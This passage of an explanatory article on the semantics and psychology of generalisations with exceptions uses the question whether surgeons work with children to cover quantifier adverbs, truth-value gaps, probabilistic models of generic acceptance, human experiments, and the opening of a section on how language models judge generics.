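# When Yes and No Both Mislead: How Language Models Should Answer Questions About Generalisations With Exceptions

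## What is being asked when someone asks whether a surgeon always works with children?

A generalisation with exceptions is a statement about a whole kind of thing that is true of some members of the kind and false of others, such as "Surgeons work with children". Paediatric surgeons operate on children, a surgeon on an adult cardiac ward may never see a child, and many general surgeons treat both children and adults. People who know all this can still hesitate when asked a yes/no question about whether surgeons work with children. Linguists and philosophers have studied such sentences since the 1970s, mostly to find out what they mean. These sentences now also matter for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because people ask them such questions in everyday words and many tests of these systems accept only "yes" or "no".

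Whether the hesitation is reasonable depends on the exact wording. Three questions sound nearly alike:

- Does a surgeon always work with children?
- Does a surgeon work with children?
- Does this surgeon work with children?

Someone who knew everything about every surgeon could answer "no" to "Does a surgeon always work with children?", at least on its most natural reading. The same person might not know how to answer "Does a surgeon work with children?", which corresponds to a generic statement, a generalisation about a kind without a word such as "all" or "most". "Does this surgeon work with children?" has an ordinary factual answer if both speakers know who the surgeon is, but no answer if nobody has picked one out.

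### What "always" counts

"Always" is an adverb of quantification, a word that specifies in how many cases something holds. The philosopher David Lewis (1975), in *Adverbs of quantification*, sorts these adverbs into six groups of near-synonyms, headed by "always", "sometimes", "never", "usually", "often" and "seldom". He starts from the idea that they quantify over moments in time, but finds it too simple. "The fog usually lifts before noon here" is plainly a claim about most days, not most moments, and "A quadratic equation usually has two different solutions" involves no times or events.

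One could try to save the idea by imagining a person who contemplates quadratic equations one after another, each for one unit of time. Lewis's reply, reported in a set of MIT lecture notes (Menéndez-Benito 2007, *Bare Plurals as Indefinites*), is that people only ever contemplate simple equations, meaning those whose coefficients could each be specified in under 10,000 pages. Almost no quadratic equations are simple in this sense, so counting moments of contemplation gives the wrong result.

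Lewis's alternative was that the adverbs count cases. A case is a way of filling in the blanks (the free variables) in a sentence. The adverb takes two such sentences with blanks, φ and ψ, and the rule for "always" is this:

Always (φ, ψ) is true if and only if every way of filling the blanks that makes φ true also makes ψ true.

A sentence with "sometimes" is true if at least one way of filling the blanks that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, and a sentence with "never" is true if none does. Linguists call the adverb the quantifier, φ the restrictor, because it limits which cases count, and ψ the scope, the condition tested in those cases. Leslie's *Generics* rewrites "Usually, when John comes home, he sleeps" as: Usually s [John comes home in s] [John sleeps in s], where s stands for a situation.

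The words "a surgeon" supply a blank. They look as though they pick out one person, but on Lewis's proposal, which Kratzer (2021), in *David Lewis and his place in the history of formal semantics*, counts among his lasting ideas, an expression like "a surgeon" only introduces a variable for the adverb to work on. That is why "A blue-eyed bear is always intelligent" amounts to "All blue-eyed bears are intelligent", although its grammatical subject is a single bear. The surgeon question has a reading on exactly this model, the every-surgeon reading:

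Always x [x is a surgeon] [x works with children]

A reading is one of the distinct meanings that a sentence can have in context, and this question has more than one. Suppose the conversation is already about a particular surgeon. Then the adverb can count that person's working occasions, as it counts visits in "When Kim visits her parents, she always takes the train", an example from Menéndez-Benito (2007), in *Habituals and Dispositionals*. This is the every-occasion reading:

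Always s [s is an occasion on which the surgeon works] [the surgeon works with children in s]

Lewis's adverbs can also fill several blanks at once, so the cases may be pairs of a surgeon and an occasion. This reading is the most demanding. If every surgeon divided the week between children and adults, it would be false, even though the every-surgeon reading would be true because each of them does work with children.

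Even if "always" means "on every occasion", it can be unclear what counts as one occasion. Menéndez-Benito lists competing paraphrases of "Caesar seldom awoke before dawn": few of his awakenings came before dawn, or few of the days of his life were days on which he awoke before dawn. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on at least one child and several adults every working day always works with children if the cases are days, but not if they are operations. Stress also affects which cases "always" covers. "John always WALKS to school" means that he walks whenever he goes to school, while "John always walks to SCHOOL" means that he goes to school whenever he walks. With the stress on "work", the surgeon question could even be about whether time with children is always work and never play. That reading is unlikely, but typed text doesn't show stress, so the reader has to work out from the rest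 of the text which cases "always" covers.

On the every-surgeon reading, the answer is "no" because at least one surgeon doesn't work with children. Suppose 99 out of 100 surgeons work with children and the other treats only adults. For that one surgeon, "x is a surgeon" is true and "x works with children" is false, so the condition for "always" fails regardless of the other 99. The answerer doesn't need to know what share of surgeons work with children, only that at least one doesn't. The fact that some do and some don't is therefore a reason to answer "no" rather than "maybe".

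On the every-occasion reading, the answer depends on which surgeon is meant. For a surgeon whose only post is at a children's hospital, the right answer is probably "yes", and a "no" about surgeons in general would mislead someone asking about that surgeon. But if no earlier conversation has singled out a particular surgeon, the every-surgeon reading is much more natural.

### Without "always"

Without "always", one counterexample is not enough to make a generalisation false. "Tigers are striped" is true even though a few tigers have no stripes, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them. Counting cases does not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", which holds of roughly one tick in a hundred, and reject "humans are right-handed", which holds of more than ninety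 humans in a hundred. Adding an adverb can reverse the verdict, since "books are paperbacks" is false but "books are usually paperbacks" is true. So one surgeon who treats only adults does not refute "a surgeon works with children", and a complete census of surgeons might not show whether it is true.

Most theorists give generic statements the same three-part form as sentences with "always", and put a silent operator, Gen, where the adverb would stand:

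Gen x [x is a surgeon] [x works with children]

They largely agree on where Gen sits. What it requires of the surgeons is the disputed part, and several rival theories exist.

The choice between "a surgeon" and "surgeons" also matters. "Madrigals are popular" and "A madrigal is polyphonic" both sound natural, but "A madrigal is popular" sounds odd. The usual explanation is that the singular suits only generalisations that follow from what the thing is, while the plural also suits those that merely happen to hold. Guerrini (2024) makes the same point in *Revisiting kind predication* by noting that "Large Language Models are popular" is true but "A Large Language Model is popular" is not. On this explanation, "Does a surgeon work with children?" leans towards a question about what the occupation involves, which favours "no", because being a surgeon doesn't require treating children. "Do surgeons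 work with children?" is easier to hear as a question about what happens in hospitals, to which "yes" is a decent reply.

"A surgeon" can also mean "some surgeon or other", as in "A surgeon is on the ward." Linguists call this the existential reading and use a substitution test to distinguish it from the generic one. On the existential reading, the sentence stays true when a wider term replaces the noun, so if a surgeon is on the ward, then a doctor is on the ward. The generic reading fails this test, because a paediatric surgeon works with children, but it doesn't follow that surgeons in general do. A parent at a small clinic who asks "Does a surgeon work with children here?" most likely wants the existential reading, so the answer is yes if at least one surgeon there does.

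"Does this surgeon work with children?" is the simplest of the three questions in form because it doesn't generalise about surgeons. If the asker is pointing at someone, that surgeon's appointments would show the answer. But without a name, photograph or earlier conversation, the answerer can't tell which surgeon is meant, and general knowledge about surgeons provides at most a probability. If the asker has no particular surgeon in mind either, no fact about an individual surgeon could settle the question.

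### Neither true nor false

The problem with the generic question resembles one that linguists have described in more detail for ordinary plurals. Suppose ten of the twenty students in a class came to the lecture. "The students came" is not true, but neither is "The students didn't come", because it conveys that none, or nearly none, of them did. Križ (2019), in *Homogeneity effects in natural language semantics*, calls a sentence false whenever its negation is true. By that definition, "The students came" is neither true nor false here. A truth-value gap is a case like this, in which people judge a meaningful sentence to be neither.

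The gap remains even when everyone can count the ten students who came. People tend to respond to such a sentence with a correction like "Well, half of them" rather than "yes" or "no". When experiments offer "neither" as an answer, many people choose it. Križ, *Homogeneity, Trivalence, and Embedded Questions* gives the rule behind this pattern. A predicate such as "came" is true of a group if it is true of every member, false if it is false of every member, and undefined otherwise. Linguists call the effect homogeneity because the sentence has a truth value only when the group is uniform in the relevant respect.

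Adding "all" to the sentence removes the gap. If ten of the twenty students came, "All the students came" is false and "Not all the students came" is true.

| Who came | "The students came" | "The students didn't come" | "All the students came" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty | true | false | true |
| Ten of twenty | neither | neither | false |
| None | false | true | false |

The word "all" changes only the middle row, where it turns "neither" into "false". It also rules out irrelevant exceptions, which the plain plural tolerates. In an example from Križ, every professor on a hiring panel is smiling at a job talk except one who never smiles at anything. "The professors are smiling" counts as a fair report, but "All the professors are smiling" is false.

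Researchers still disagree about why the two effects vanish together. Križ and Spector (2020), in *Interpreting plural predication*, trace both to underspecification. On their account, a plural sentence has several candidate interpretations and counts as true if all of them are true, false if all are false, and neither otherwise. Others treat the effect as an inference that listeners add, or as a cognitive bias. *Homogeneity in (non)monotonic contexts* (2024) tested these explanations against the truth-value-gap approach in more complex sentences, and the results favoured a version of the gap approach.

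### Does "always" work like "all"?

The literature only partly supports applying the table to surgeons, with the generic sentence in place of "The students came" and the "always" sentence in place of "All the students came".

Križ reports the effect for generics. "Dogs are intelligent" conveys that pretty much all dogs are, "Dogs aren't intelligent" conveys that pretty much none are, and neither sentence covers the cases in between. A talk abstract, Križ, *Musings on Homogeneity and Non-Maximality*, also groups generics with plurals and conditionals. But according to the 2019 survey, a fully explicit analysis for generics is still missing. The survey also reports that quantifiers remove the gap whether they attach to the noun or act as adverbs. Its adverb examples are "everywhere" and "throughout", and it does not discuss "always" in this role.

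Evidence on "always" comes from sentences about one person's habits. Feinmann (2021), in *Distinguishing Homogeneity from Vagueness*, considers a man who reads the newspaper on two Sundays a month. "John reads the newspaper on Sundays" is then neither true nor false, while "John always reads the newspaper on Sundays" is false. Mendes, in *An existential semantics for habituals*, finds the same with "John smokes when he's anxious". Once "always" is added, the sentence is either true or false, and it no longer allows exceptions. These examples closely match the every-occasion reading. If a surgeon sees children on half her working days, "She works with children when she's on duty" should be neither true nor false, and "She always works with children when she's on duty" should be false.

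If the question is about every surgeon, the claim that adding "always" changes a sentence from neither true nor false to false is an extrapolation. It is reasonable because, under Lewis's rule, "always" applies to all cases as "all" applies to all students, and a single surgeon either works with children or doesn't (borderline practices aside). Two things count against treating it as established. First, Guerrini traces the gap between true and false in plural generics to a structure that "lions hunt" shares with "the lions hunt", and argues that "a lion hunts" lacks that structure, so "a surgeon works with children" may have no gap from this source for "always" to remove. Second, "ducks lay eggs" is true although half of all ducks or more never lay one, whereas under the rule for "The students came", a half-and-half split would make the sentence neither true nor false.

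The plain "no" to the "always" question follows from Lewis's rule alone. It is still uncertain whether the discomfort with the generic question is the same discomfort that people feel about the ten students.

### Five reasons why yes or no may be unavailable

A forced choice allows only the answers offered, here "yes" and "no". A third answer is any other answer that a format permits, such as "maybe", "sometimes", "it depends" or "unknown". The argument for permitting a third answer is that "yes" and "no" are sometimes both wrong or both unjustified. This can happen with questions like the surgeon question for at least five reasons.

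1. The kind has exceptions. Some surgeons work with children and others don't, and a generic question contains no word to fix how many would be enough. An answerer can know every relevant fact and still have no clean "yes" or "no" to give.

2. The question has several readings, and they call for different answers. "Does a surgeon always work with children?" gets a "no" if it is about every surgeon, and may get a "yes" if it is about the working days of one surgeon at a children's hospital. Each reading can be perfectly clear by itself.

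3. The context is missing. "Does this surgeon work with children?" has only one relevant reading, but the answer depends on who the surgeon is, and nothing in the conversation has fixed that. The same goes for a question about "the surgeons here" when the answerer doesn't know where "here" is.

4. The case is borderline. Take a surgeon who treats adults and who twice last year operated on a patient of sixteen. Does that surgeon work with children? "Children" and "work with" both have fuzzy edges, and learning more about the two operations need not help. Feinmann offers a test that separates this from the trouble with exceptions. A speaker who knows that James measures exactly 1.79 metres can still naturally be unsure whether he counts as tall. But if the speaker knows that James reads a newspaper on exactly three mornings a week, it sounds very odd to profess the same doubt about "James reads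 the newspaper in the morning". Borderline cases leave people unsure whether a sentence is true, while a mixed record leaves them sure that it is neither true nor false.

5. The answerer doesn't know. The surgeon has a name, the question has one clear meaning, the practice is not borderline, and a definite "yes" or "no" exists, perhaps on the hospital's website. The answerer simply hasn't got it, and somebody else might.

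## When do people accept a generalisation that has exceptions, and what do they conclude from it?

To answer "Do surgeons work with children?", people have to decide how many surgeons are enough for a "yes". No single cut-off for prevalence, the share of a kind's members that have the property, can explain their answers, because in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, people accept a generalisation about ticks at about 1% and reject one about right-handed humans at over 90%. People can also judge two generalisations differently when the prevalence is the same. About half of all robins lay eggs and about half are female, yet *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2016) notes that "Robins lay eggs" sounds true and "Robins are female" does not. The paper also borrows an example with 100% prevalence from the linguist Ariel Cohen. If all nine justices of the US Supreme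 Court happened to have even social security numbers, "Supreme Court Justices have even social security numbers" would still sound false.

Suppose that 30% of surgeons work with children. (This figure and all later figures about surgeons are invented.) Whether "Surgeons work with children" is true at 30% depends on what generics mean, and the main theories disagree about that.

### What could make it true

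According to Cohen, a generic can be true in two ways, both based on probability. "Tigers are striped" is true absolutely, because a randomly chosen tiger is more likely than not to have stripes. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" would be true relatively, because a random tick is more likely to carry the disease than a random member of the alternative kinds, even if both chances are small. If 30% of surgeons work with children, the generalisation that surgeons do so fails the absolute test, but it passes the relative one if fewer than 30% of people in other jobs work with children.

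Cohen adds a restriction to exclude sentences like "bees are sterile", which is false although most bees are sterile workers. The condition has to hold in every salient subgroup of the kind, and it doesn't hold for queen bees. The restriction would also make "Surgeons work with children" false, because some surgeons operate only on adults. But people don't seem to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone in which adults were quite willing to accept a generic about a property found in only one salient subgroup. Without the restriction, the absolute test counts "humans are right-handed" as true.

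Other philosophers, including Bernhard Nickel, connect generics to what is normal for a kind. In one version of the idea, "dogs have four legs" is true because every dog would have four legs if things went as normally as possible for it, and the three-legged ones have had an accident or a birth defect. A surgeon who never treats a child isn't abnormal, and neither is one who treats only children. So on this version "Surgeons work with children" and "Surgeons don't work with children" are both false, which fits the discomfort with the question. But this version doesn't easily explain why people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", because it isn't normal for a tick to carry it. "Ducks lay eggs" is also a problem. Some defenders say that it is really about female ducks, but if a generic can be restricted to females, "ducks are female" should be true.

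Leslie (2012) looks to psychology instead. On this view, generics express the mind's most basic way of generalising, which depends on what a property is as well as how common it is. Tessler and Goodman give the resulting rule that a generic can be true when only some members of a kind have the property, provided the property is characteristic of the kind, or striking in the way that dangers are, and the other members simply lack it. If the other members have a rival property instead, or if the property is neither characteristic nor striking, almost all members must have it. "Robins lay eggs" can be true because male robins simply don't lay eggs, but "Robins are female" is false because male robins have a rival property, being male. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true because the disease is dangerous. Working with children is neither characteristic of surgery nor dangerous, so 30% is far too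 few for the generic to be true.

It is uncertain whether danger matters as much as this account needs. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) ran three preregistered experiments with made-up generics. Danger made people more willing to accept them, but the effect looked smaller than earlier theories and experiments had suggested.

Rachel Sterken attributes the variation to context. On her account, the meaning of the silent operator Gen depends on context, much as the person "I" refers to depends on who is speaking. When a parent teaches a child "cats are black", the sentence seems to be true only if all cats are black, but when a pupil says it in answer to a teacher who asks what colours cats come in, it is true if some are. A pupil listing jobs that involve children could then truly say "surgeons work with children" if 30% of surgeons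 did, though perhaps a hospital manager planning staff training could not. One worry is that this account makes generics too flexible, since "ravens are white" seems false whatever the speaker has in mind.

Anne Bosse argues that the content of a generic is itself loose, because it doesn't specify which generalisation is being made. On this account, a generic is true if at least one of several more specific generalisations is true. Much then depends on which generalisations count. If "some surgeons work with children" is enough to make the generic about surgeons true, it is hard to see why "some tigers are albinos" isn't enough to make "tigers are albinos" true, even though people reject that generic.

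### A model that predicts how many people say "yes"

Unlike these theories, Tessler and Goodman's model predicts what share of people will accept a given sentence. It treats accepting a generic as deciding whether saying it would help a listener who knows less.

The model starts from a simple meaning: a generic is true if the prevalence p is above some threshold θ. "Some" has a threshold of 0 and "most" a threshold of one half. A generic has no fixed threshold, so the listener treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Prevalence here is how likely the next member of the kind is expected to have the property, rather than the proportion of current members that have it. This definition handles the Supreme Court example, because people presumably give the next justice a 50% chance of having an even number, whatever numbers the current nine have.

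Before hearing anything, the listener has a rough idea of how common the property is across comparable kinds. Call this distribution P(p) and its mean m. On hearing the generic, the listener favours prevalences that would clear more of the possible thresholds. A prevalence of 0.8 clears 80% of them and a prevalence of 0.1 clears 10%, so each prevalence gets a weight equal to itself:

L(p | generic) = p × P(p) / m

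Dividing by m makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The speaker knows p and chooses between uttering the generic and staying silent, which would leave the listener with P(p). What matters to the speaker is how much probability the listener ends up giving to the true prevalence. The generic multiplies that probability by p/m. The chance that the speaker endorses the generic is therefore

r / (1 + r), where r = (p/m)^λ

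The exponent λ sets how strongly the speaker favours the more helpful option. At λ = 1, the speaker's odds of choosing the generic are p to m, and a higher λ pushes the choice closer to a clear "yes" or "no".

If p equals m, the listener learns nothing new from the generic, and the model gives 0.5. This is the case for "Robins are female", since nearly every kind of animal is about half female. "Robins lay eggs" scores higher because many kinds of animal lay no eggs, which puts m well below one half. For ticks, suppose that the average rate of carrying Lyme disease across comparable animals is 0.1% (also an invented figure). Then the ticks' rate of 1% is ten times the average, and the model gives 0.91 even at λ = 1.

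The same arithmetic gives opposite results for surgeons depending on the comparison group. At 30%, surgeons stand out from jobs in general if on average 10% of the people in a job work with children. Compared with doctors of all kinds, they fall below the average if it is 50%. The contrast is sharper with the paper's best-fitting λ of 2.47.

Someone answering a yes/no question can't stay silent. Tessler and Goodman report similar results when they replaced silence with the negation of the generic. "No" is true when the prevalence does not exceed the threshold, so a listener who hears "no" weights each prevalence p by 1 − p. The ratio r is then the odds p/(1 − p) divided by the odds m/(1 − m), with the quotient again raised to the power λ.

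| Surgeons (p = 0.3) compared with | m | "Yes" rather than silence, λ = 1 | "Yes" rather than silence, λ = 2.47 | "Yes" rather than "no", λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people in all jobs | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| doctors of all kinds | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about surgeons and still give different answers, because the question doesn't say whom to compare surgeons with. One person may be comparing them with teachers and bus drivers, and the other with paediatricians and GPs.

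Tessler and Goodman tested this effect of comparison directly, using invented herbs. Participants saw how often each of ten herbs had made animals sleepy, then learned the result for one more herb and answered "yes" or "no" to a sentence like "Herb X makes the animals sleepy". When nearly all the other herbs worked reliably, very few people said "yes" about a herb that worked 20% of the time, and about half said "yes" about one that worked 70% of the time. When most of the other herbs did nothing and the rest worked only weakly, at least half said "yes" about the 20% herb and almost everyone did about the 70% herb.

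The model also did well on familiar generics. In one experiment, 96 people agreed or disagreed with thirty sentences about animals, and a separate group estimated how common each property was in various species. Prevalence alone explained 51% of the variation in agreement. Adding cue validity, which is how strongly a property indicates membership of the kind, raised this to 73%. The full model explained 99.8%. A version with one fixed threshold for all sentences explained 93%, but it could only sort sentences into true, false and neither. It rated "Tigers eat people" as highly as "Peacocks have beautiful feathers", although 99% of participants accepted the peacock sentence and only 69% accepted the tiger one. The model also accounts for generics that sound odd even though the property is common. "Sharks don't eat people" gets only about 0.4, because practically no animals eat people and the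 sentence suggests that sharks never do.

Tessler and Goodman acknowledge a weakness in their model, which is that it doesn't select the comparison class. They assumed animals, people or causes because these seemed natural. If Canadians are compared with other nationalities, the model gives "Canadians are right-handed" a value of about 0.5, because the rate of right-handedness is the same in both groups. "Humans are right-handed" invites a comparison with other animals. If right-handedness is much rarer among them, the model predicts that people will accept the sentence, but people are supposed to reject it. Comparing humans with some other class can correct the prediction, but then the explanation depends on a choice the model doesn't make.

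In the model, a generic is also vague in the same way as "tall". This doesn't fit well with Feinmann's contrast between "tall" and sentences about habits, because uncertainty about the threshold should make doubt sound equally natural in both.

*Generics and Alternatives* measures how assertable a generic is by subtracting the prevalence among the alternatives from the prevalence in the kind, instead of dividing them, as the ratio p/m does. For surgeons, the two measures agree on direction. The difference is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 compared with all jobs, and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 compared with doctors. For ticks, the ratio is large but the difference is small. With the invented rate of 0.1% for other animals, the ratio is 10 but the difference is less than one percentage point, so a difference measure needs another factor, such as danger, to explain why people accept the sentence.

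### Prevalence and cue validity in people's judgements

Bayes' rule links cue validity to the model's ratio. The chance that something with the property belongs to the kind equals the chance before the property was known, multiplied by p/m. With the invented figures, learning that a worker works with children triples the chance that the worker is a surgeon, but learning that a doctor works with children reduces the chance that the doctor is a surgeon to 60% of what it was.

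Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, measured how well prevalence and cue validity each predict acceptance. They used 84 generics from earlier work and recruited 456 people. One group rated how acceptable each sentence was, from −3 ("Definitely reject") through 0 ("Not sure") to +3 ("Definitely accept"), and said what they were comparing the kind with. Another group estimated prevalence, by answering questions like "Suppose you encounter a duck X. How likely is it that X lays eggs?", or rated cue validity from −3 to +3.

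When asked about the comparison, people judging "Dolls wear dresses" mostly had other toys in mind. The average cue-validity rating was 2.00 when the question was about a toy that wears dresses, compared with 0.47 in an earlier study that did not mention toys.

For the 64 sentences that ascribe a feature to a kind, the regression was:

acceptance = −1.81 + 0.04 × prevalence + 1.16 × cue validity − 0.01 × prevalence × cue validity

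Prevalence runs from 0 to 100. Prevalence and cue validity both raise acceptance, and the negative last term means each matters less as the other rises. With these rounded coefficients, one extra point of cue validity adds about 1.0 to acceptance at a prevalence of 20, but about 0.4 at a prevalence of 80. People accepted all thirty sentences with high cue validity, even "Mosquitoes carry Malaria", though they estimated that only 24% of mosquitoes do. Among the other 34 sentences, acceptance mostly followed prevalence.

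So if people accept a 30% generic, it must be largely because its cue validity is high. It seems unlikely to be high for surgeons, because learning that somebody works with children makes most people think of teachers first.

The four sentences that got negative ratings despite an estimated prevalence above 60% were all about people: "Teachers are female", "Humans are over 3 years old", "Canadians are right-handed" and "Engineers are male". "Engineers are male" had the lowest rating of the four, at −1.29, with an estimated prevalence of 69%. Ryu and colleagues suggest that exceptions come to mind more easily when the subject is people, or that raters don't want to endorse a stereotype. Four sentences are too few to decide between these explanations, but either could make someone hesitate to accept a generalisation about surgeons for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

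Some of the textbook puzzles look different when ordinary people are surveyed. The participants in this study put the chance that a tick carries Lyme disease at about 51%, so those who accept that ticks carry it may be overestimating the rate rather than accepting the generalisation at the true rate of 1%. They also gave a duck a 70% chance of laying eggs and a 52% chance of being female, which can't both be right. "Books are paperbacks", which semanticists routinely call false, got a mildly positive rating of 0.97. Mirabile and colleagues likewise found that people endorse some of the standard examples less than the literature assumes. The 1% and 90% cases still show that the real figures don't determine whether people accept a generalisation, but they are weaker evidence about how people treat figures they believe.

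### What a listener concludes from "yes"

People infer a much higher prevalence from a generic than they require before accepting it as true. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) demonstrated this with made-up animals, and *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes their method. One group read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them, giving an average answer of about 95%. The other group was told that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches have purple feathers and said whether the same sentence was true. The average prevalence at which they said "true" was about 70%.

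That 70% is the average of all the levels that a participant accepted, not the minimum. Someone who said "true" at 50%, 70% and 90% and "false" below that would score 70. Some participants accepted the sentences at 10% or 30%. Sentences with "most" produced no such gap between the evidence people required and the conclusion they drew.

In a study with 213 adults, Cella and colleagues repeated the comparison with made-up groups of people as well as animals. The gap was about as large for people as for animals. A supplementary study found that, without any generic, participants expected members of these human groups to vary more than members of the animal kinds. The generic seems to have overridden that expectation. This is a mild problem for Tessler and Goodman's model, in which different prior expectations should normally lead to different conclusions, and Cella and colleagues had said in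 advance that such a pattern would mean updating the model. But the result doesn't refute the model, because how much variation people expect within a group is not quite the same as the model's P(p).

A bare "yes" to "Do surgeons work with children?" asserts the generic "Surgeons work with children." The answerer may say yes because 30% of surgeons do, and a listener who knows little about surgeons may conclude that nearly all do. The answerer hasn't lied, and may not notice the problem because the generic was acceptable by their own standard.

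Tessler and Goodman's equations show how large the misunderstanding can get. Suppose a listener knows that in 80 out of 100 jobs nobody works with children, in 10 jobs 30% of people do, and in the last 10 jobs 70% do. The mean is 10%, as in the first row of the table. The listener doesn't know which group surgeons belong to.

- After "yes", the listener rules out the 80 jobs and gives the 70% jobs more weight than the 30% jobs, in the ratio seven to three. The expected share of surgeons who work with children rises from 10% to 58%.
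- After "no", the expected share falls to about 5%.

The true figure is 30%, so the listener's estimate is 28 points too high after "yes" or 25 points too low after "no". The speaker in the model still prefers "yes", because the listener then gives the correct figure a 30% chance, compared with about 8% after "no". After "some do", the listener would give it a 50% chance, if they take "some" to mean only "more than none".

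A slightly longer answer can also correct part of the misunderstanding. "Elephants live in Africa and Asia" is plainly acceptable, although it can't be true both that most elephants live in Africa and that most live in Asia. In Tessler and Goodman's simulation, a listener who has heard only "Elephants live in Africa" concludes that most or all of them do, then after hearing "and Asia" concludes that some live in Africa and others in Asia. They had not yet tested this on people. If it holds, "Surgeons work with children and adults" should mislead less than "yes", even though it contains no figure.

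### When the question contains "all"

Overinterpreting a generic is understandable, because the sentence doesn't say how many members of the kind it covers. But people sometimes make a similar mistake when the sentence does say. In *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) asked 56 adults to answer "yes" or "no" to statements that began with "all", began with "some", or had neither word. For properties characteristic of a kind but limited to one sex, as in "all ducks lay eggs", participants said "yes" to the "all" version 51% of the time. Leslie and colleagues call this generic overgeneralisation, meaning that people judge the "all" statement as if it were the generic.

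They tested several less interesting explanations. One was that people understood "all ducks" as all kinds of duck, or as all the relevant ducks. When participants were told that there were 431 million ducks in the world, to make them think of individual birds, agreement fell but was still 30%. Ignorance about whether males lay eggs didn't fully explain the agreement either. Participants who first judged sentences like "male ducks lay eggs" still accepted the matching "all" statement 32% of the time. On 19% of trials, participants rejected the sentence about males and then accepted the "all" statement.

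The error depends heavily on the property. Agreement was only 13% for common but incidental properties, as in "all cars have radios", and 14% for dangerous ones, as in "all sharks attack swimmers". Working with children is incidental to being a surgeon, so most people should get "Do all surgeons work with children?" right. Leslie and colleagues give "doctors heal people" as an example of a characteristic property, so a question like "Do all doctors heal people?" looks riskier. The experiments tested "all", not "always", so applying the result to "Does a surgeon always work with children?" assumes that people respond to the two words in similar ways, though the words do mean much the same if the question is about every surgeon.

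In an earlier study by Hollander, Gelman and Star, which Leslie and colleagues describe, three-year-olds gave the same answers to "Do all shoes have laces?", "Do shoes have laces?" and "Do some shoes have laces?", while four-year-olds and adults distinguished between the questions. Leslie and colleagues think these results and the adult results support the idea that generics are the mind's default way of generalising, and that even adults sometimes fall back on it. The adult results fit that idea well, but they don't rule out that people use "all" more loosely in everyday speech than in logic.

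### More than two options

When people can answer only "yes" or "no", a split result is hard to interpret. In Tessler and Goodman's experiment, the first author marked some sentences in advance as indeterminate, and people endorsed these 38% of the time. It may be that 38% of people thought the sentences true and the rest thought them false, or that nearly everyone thought them neither and had to pick a button. The model can't distinguish these explanations, because it predicts a probability of endorsement and doesn't represent "neither" separately.

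Križ and Chemla (2015) designed experiments to separate these possibilities, using plural sentences such as "The students came". In one method, some judgements were about whether a sentence was "completely true" or not, and others about whether it was "completely false" or not. A sentence judged to be neither suggests a gap. In the other method, participants chose between "completely true", "completely false" and "neither". The results supported a gap for these plurals, including under negation. A sentence about surgeons in general is a different kind of sentence, but the method would need little change to show whether people who say "no" at 30% think the generic is completely false or merely not true.

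A middle option helps only if its meaning is clear. The midpoint of Ryu and colleagues' scale was labelled "Not sure". A rater who knows exactly how many ducks are female, and finds "Ducks are female" neither true nor false, has no good way to record that on the scale. The average rating of −0.30 could come from such raters, from people who don't know much about ducks, or from mild disagreement among the rest.

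Tessler and Goodman had the same problem when they used a slider to ask how likely it was that a female animal was a robin. People tended to leave the slider near the middle, although the right answer is close to zero because few female animals are robins. Participants seem to have used 50% to mean "I don't know". The artefact disappeared when they asked participants to name an animal instead.

An average near the middle of a scale can also come from people who are sure of opposite answers. In their last experiment, Leslie and colleagues showed participants pairs like "all ducks lay eggs" and "some ducks don't lay eggs" and asked which one they agreed with more, on a scale from 1 to 6. For properties limited to one sex, the mean was 3.56, almost halfway. But individual answers clustered towards the two ends because, roughly speaking, one group was confident of the true sentence and the other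 of the false one.

### Is "neither" a real verdict?

Some philosophers would say that participants who choose "neither" are describing something other than a truth value. In *Against Truth-Value Gaps* (2003), Michael Glanzberg argues that everything people assert is either true or false. He reasons that to assert something is to present it as true, so an assertion succeeds if things are as the speaker presents them and otherwise fails, and to fail in this way is to be false. If a sentence really does seem to be neither true nor false, then on his view the speaker hasn't made a definite claim with it.

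If "Surgeons work with children" makes a definite claim, then the claim is either true or false when 30% of surgeons do so, and the question has a correct "yes" or "no" answer. If it doesn't, perhaps because nothing has settled whether surgeons are being compared with bus drivers or paediatricians, the right response is to ask what the speaker means.

Defenders of gaps can accept that an assertion either succeeds or fails and still deny that "no" is a good answer whenever "yes" fails. "No" is an assertion too, and it can also fail. When ten of the twenty students came, a "no" to "Did the students come?" wrongly conveys that practically none did, so calling "The students came" false doesn't make "no" a good answer. Glanzberg's side can reply that "no" strictly means only "that's not so", and that listeners add the "practically none" part. That may be right for some uses of "no", but it would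 be easier to believe if people judged the mixed cases completely false when given that option. For plurals, many choose "neither" instead.

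## How do language models judge statements that have exceptions?

Language models accept some generics and reject others partly for the same reasons people do. The newest evidence comes from Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* They gave twelve models the 84 sentences that Ryu and colleagues had tested on people, along with 732 naturally occurring generics from a collection called ConGen. Six of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four were larger, including GPT-4.1. The other two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, were 2026 reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

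Each model judged acceptability, prevalence and cue validity using the same questions and scales as Ryu and colleagues' participants. The ConGen sentences have no human ratings, so the comparison with people is indirect for those sentences.

### What makes a model accept a generic

Prevalence and cue validity together explain 55% of the variation in people's ratings of the 64 sentences from Ryu and colleagues that attribute a feature to a kind. They explain between 3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 42% (Llama 3.1 70B) of the variation in the models' ratings, and only 10% and 12% for the two reasoning models. The real gap is probably smaller, because each human rating is an average over many people, which evens out individual quirks, whereas each model gave a single whole number per question. When Abassy and colleagues replaced a model's own estimates of prevalence and cue validity with averages over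 people or over several models, the human pattern, in which prevalence matters less as cue validity rises, became clearer.

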